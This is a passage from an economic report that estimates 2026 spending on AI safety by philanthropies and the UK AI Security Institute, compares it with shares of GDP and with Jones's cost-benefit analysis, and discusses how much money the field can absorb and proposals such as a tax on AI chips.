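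Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers model safety, but also biosecurity, cyber security and the effects of AI on young people, so part of the money has little to do with extinction.

The British government has published detailed figures. Its science and technology department, DSIT, planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models, £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the same four years, that would raise the yearly budget to £90 million. The dollar amounts below use the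 exchange rate from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

| Funder | Published figure | What it covers | Counted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion, 2026 | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding; some multi-year commitments | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million, first half of 2026 | Its own grants and those it recommends | $354 million |
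| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, 2026 | Model safety, biosecurity, cyber security, young people | $130 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | Up to $100 million, 2026 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; may include other causes | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned | Mostly existential risk from AI | $40 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million in a typical year | Small grants to individuals and new projects | $6 million |
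| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million, 2026/27 | Testing and research, before the October addition | $80 million |
| Total | | | $1,710 million |

*Published figures from Coefficient Giving, Zaremba, DSIT and the funder bulletin. The conversion to dollars, the $177 million and the total are own calculations.*

The total is a high estimate because it uses the top of each range and counts multi-year commitments in full. It leaves out some smaller funds and money that would otherwise be counted twice. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new fund, is giving about $20 million in its first round, but some of that money comes from the Long-Term Future Fund and the main donors behind Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

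The AISI's Alignment Project raises the same problem. It has more than £27 million for research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supports 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists more than a dozen backers, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and two British research agencies. The institute also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's budget may already include the Challenge Fund.

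A broader total would add biological and cyber defence. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026. The British package from October includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the package's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. Nvidia, the chip maker, has pledged British AI safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

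Adding all of this, and counting the whole British package in a single year, brings the total to about $2.7 billion (own calculation). This is also a high estimate, because credits and computing probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

Neither total includes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, or the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on powerful models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thinks the EU office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards and describes private nonprofits stepping in to help. Its recommendations include one such effort, a team at the research group FAR.AI, at $500,000. If the two government bodies together spent $500 million a year on safety, the smaller total would rise from $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion, which would hardly change the comparison with Jones's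 figures.

### Spending inside AI companies

Company spending could change the comparison much more. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but gives no amount. Their grants to outsiders are small. The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body, awarded just over $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

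The companies' budgets are so large that even a small share spent on safety would exceed the grants. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. One percent of that would be about $7.3 billion, more than four times the total in the table.

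Company spending is also hard to classify, because companies would do some of the work that reduces existential risk even if nobody feared extinction. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, and protecting a model from theft keeps it away from competitors as well as terrorists.

### How large the gap is

| | Amount per year | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Multiple of the 2026 total |
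|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants and the UK institute | $1.7 billion | 0.0055% | 0.0014% | 1 |
| The same, with biological and cyber defence and donated computing | $2.7 billion | 0.0088% | 0.0023% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% of US GDP | $31 billion | 0.1% | 0.026% | 18 |
| Amount Jones finds easy to justify | $100 billion | 0.32% | 0.083% | 58 |
| US climate spending | $186–372 billion | 0.6–1.2% | 0.16–0.31% | 109–218 |
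| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion | 1% | 0.26% | 181 |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | $725 billion | 2.3% | 0.60% | 424 |
| Average of Jones's simulations | $2.5 trillion | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1,470 |

*Own calculations, with US GDP of $31 trillion and world GDP assumed to be $120 trillion. The climate percentages are from Lashkari, and the 8.1% is Jones's result with his own accounting of the cost.*

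The comparison with US GDP makes spending look larger than it is, because the spending includes British money and grants to researchers in several countries. Extinction would kill people everywhere, so world GDP is arguably the better denominator. One per cent of world GDP would be $1.2 trillion, about 700 times the 2026 spending total (own calculation).

The gap has narrowed quickly. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) estimated world spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. That estimate of 2024 spending was too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. One percent of US GDP is about 180 times the 2026 total.

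Philanthropy could not close the rest of the gap. The OpenAI Foundation plans to put $25 billion into AI resilience and life sciences over the coming years, which is less than 0.1% of one year's US GDP. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates that about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, before any deductions, could flow from the AI boom. Spending 1% of US GDP a year would use that up in about 14 months (own calculation), so a programme of that size would need tax money.

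Both yardsticks show that the economy can spend such amounts on other things. The four technology companies planned to invest more than $400 for every dollar in the 2026 total, though some of that investment has nothing to do with AI. They expect to earn the money back, whereas safety research may earn its funders nothing. Climate spending is a closer parallel, but Lashkari, who takes his figure for it from Busch and Hsu (2023), points out that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes than AI risk. Climate spending can also benefit the people who pay for it, as when a wind farm supplies them with electricity.

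### Whether the gap means underinvestment

Whether society should spend more depends on how much risk the next dollar removes. Growiec and Prettner conclude that it should because it spends far less than it would be willing to pay, but that gap alone is not enough to show this.

Under the break-even test described earlier, the same gap between current spending and 0.1% of GDP may or may not be worth closing, depending on the baseline risk and the risk function. Current spending of $1.7 billion a year for ten years costs about $50 per American and pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0005 percentage points. Raising it to 0.1% of GDP would have to lower the probability by a further 0.0086 points. If the baseline risk is 1%, the increase lowers it by only about 0.003 points with the exponential risk function, so it isn't worth the cost. With the square-root function,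 the increase lowers the risk by about 0.025 points and is worth nearly three times its cost. If the baseline risk is 10%, the increase is worth its cost with either function (own calculations).

Money for AI safety could also be used to save lives in other ways. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post commented that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates aid programmes, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the value of a statistical life (VSL) that Jones uses. If they could do so on a much larger scale, $17 billion, or ten years of AI safety spending at the 2026 level, would save 3.4 million people. To save as many lives in expectation, the same spending on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, counting everyone in the world (own calculation). Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones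 was making the kind of case governments make, which counts American lives at the official value, and was not looking for the best charity. A safety programme can therefore be worth its cost by a government's measure and still be a worse use of a donor's money than malaria prevention.

### How fast the field can use more money

Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main obstacle to having more impact, and sees more promising projects than people to work on them, so it has sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. In 2026 it also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, but it still expects to turn down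 many good proposals.

It also encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. That may attract good people from other work, but if the number of qualified researchers hardly changes, higher pay raises spending without adding much research. At $1 million per researcher a year, including computing, $100 billion would employ 100,000 people, about five times the number of researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey (own calculation).

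In the main case of PierreChuzeville's scenario model, money available for AI safety rises to $6.84 billion a year in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to sell their stakes. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it well that year, 4.2 times the 2025 level. By 2032 about $20 billion is unspent for lack of projects, and the field cannot absorb the full yearly amount until 2033. Even the capacity assumed for 2035, $14.9 billion a year, is less than 0.05% of today's US GDP.

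Some of the model's numbers already look too low, though it is not a forecast. It starts from $220 million of spending in 2025, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. Coefficient Giving also expects to commit more in 2026 than the model's limit on what the whole field can use well in 2028. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference, and committing money quickly does not prove that anyone will use it well.

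The capacity to absorb spending also differs between types of mitigation. Research on how to control AI needs people with rare skills, while protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, two of the OpenAI Foundation's biosecurity priorities, mostly need factories. Researchers can also spend large sums on computing if they have experiments that need it. Pausing AI development needs hardly any new staff, so a society that decided to give up 1% of its output could do so much faster by delaying AI than by hiring researchers.

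These limits weaken the case for Jones's constant yearly share, which assumes the field can spend as much in the first year as in the tenth. They also support expanding early, because organisations take time to grow. Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to spend now, arguing that organisations gain more from money today than in two years.

### Why companies and countries underpay

A company that makes its AI safer bears the whole cost but gets very little of the benefit. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $10 million, that is worth $34 billion to Americans as a whole. If the company is worth $1 trillion and has 10,000 employees, its owners gain $10 million in expected value and its employees gain about $1 million. The benefit to the country is 34 times the cost, but the benefit to the company's owners and employees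 is only about 1% of the cost (own hypothetical calculation). Fear of lawsuits makes companies careful about smaller accidents, but it doesn't deter them from risking extinction because no one would survive to sue.

Competition makes this worse. In an interview with Gilson, Jones calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing because the others would carry on, and that it should stay in the race because it may be safer than its rivals. The laboratories could therefore keep racing even if they would all prefer to go slower. Governments are similarly tempted to let other countries pay, as with asteroid defence.

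Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, but he does not propose a rate. If half of the $725 billion in capital spending went on chips, a 10% tax would raise about $36 billion a year, slightly more than 0.1% of US GDP. Raising $100 billion would require a rate of about 28%, and raising 1% of GDP would require about 86%. This report's calculations assume that companies would buy as many chips as before, which is unrealistic at the higher rates.

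If companies bought fewer chips, the tax would raise less money but slow AI development, which might itself lower the risk. However, the best tax rate for slowing development may not raise the best amount for research. A 1% extinction risk has an expected harm of $34 trillion for Americans. Making chip buyers pay for all of it over ten years would require a tax of more than nine times the price of the chips (own calculation). Hardly anyone would buy chips at that price, and if they did, the revenue would be more than any research programme could use. A government could instead choose a moderate rate and decide separately how much to spend on safety.

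A chip tax also charges a hospital's drug research at the same rate as the training of the most dangerous model, and it doesn't reward companies for using their chips more safely. Exemptions or refunds for approved safety work would help, but someone would have to judge which work qualified. A tax in one country might also lead companies to build their data centres elsewhere. Jones suggested to Gilson that advanced AI be controlled somewhat like nuclear weapons, through international agreements and institutions, though he thinks AI may be harder to contain because many more people could have access to it.
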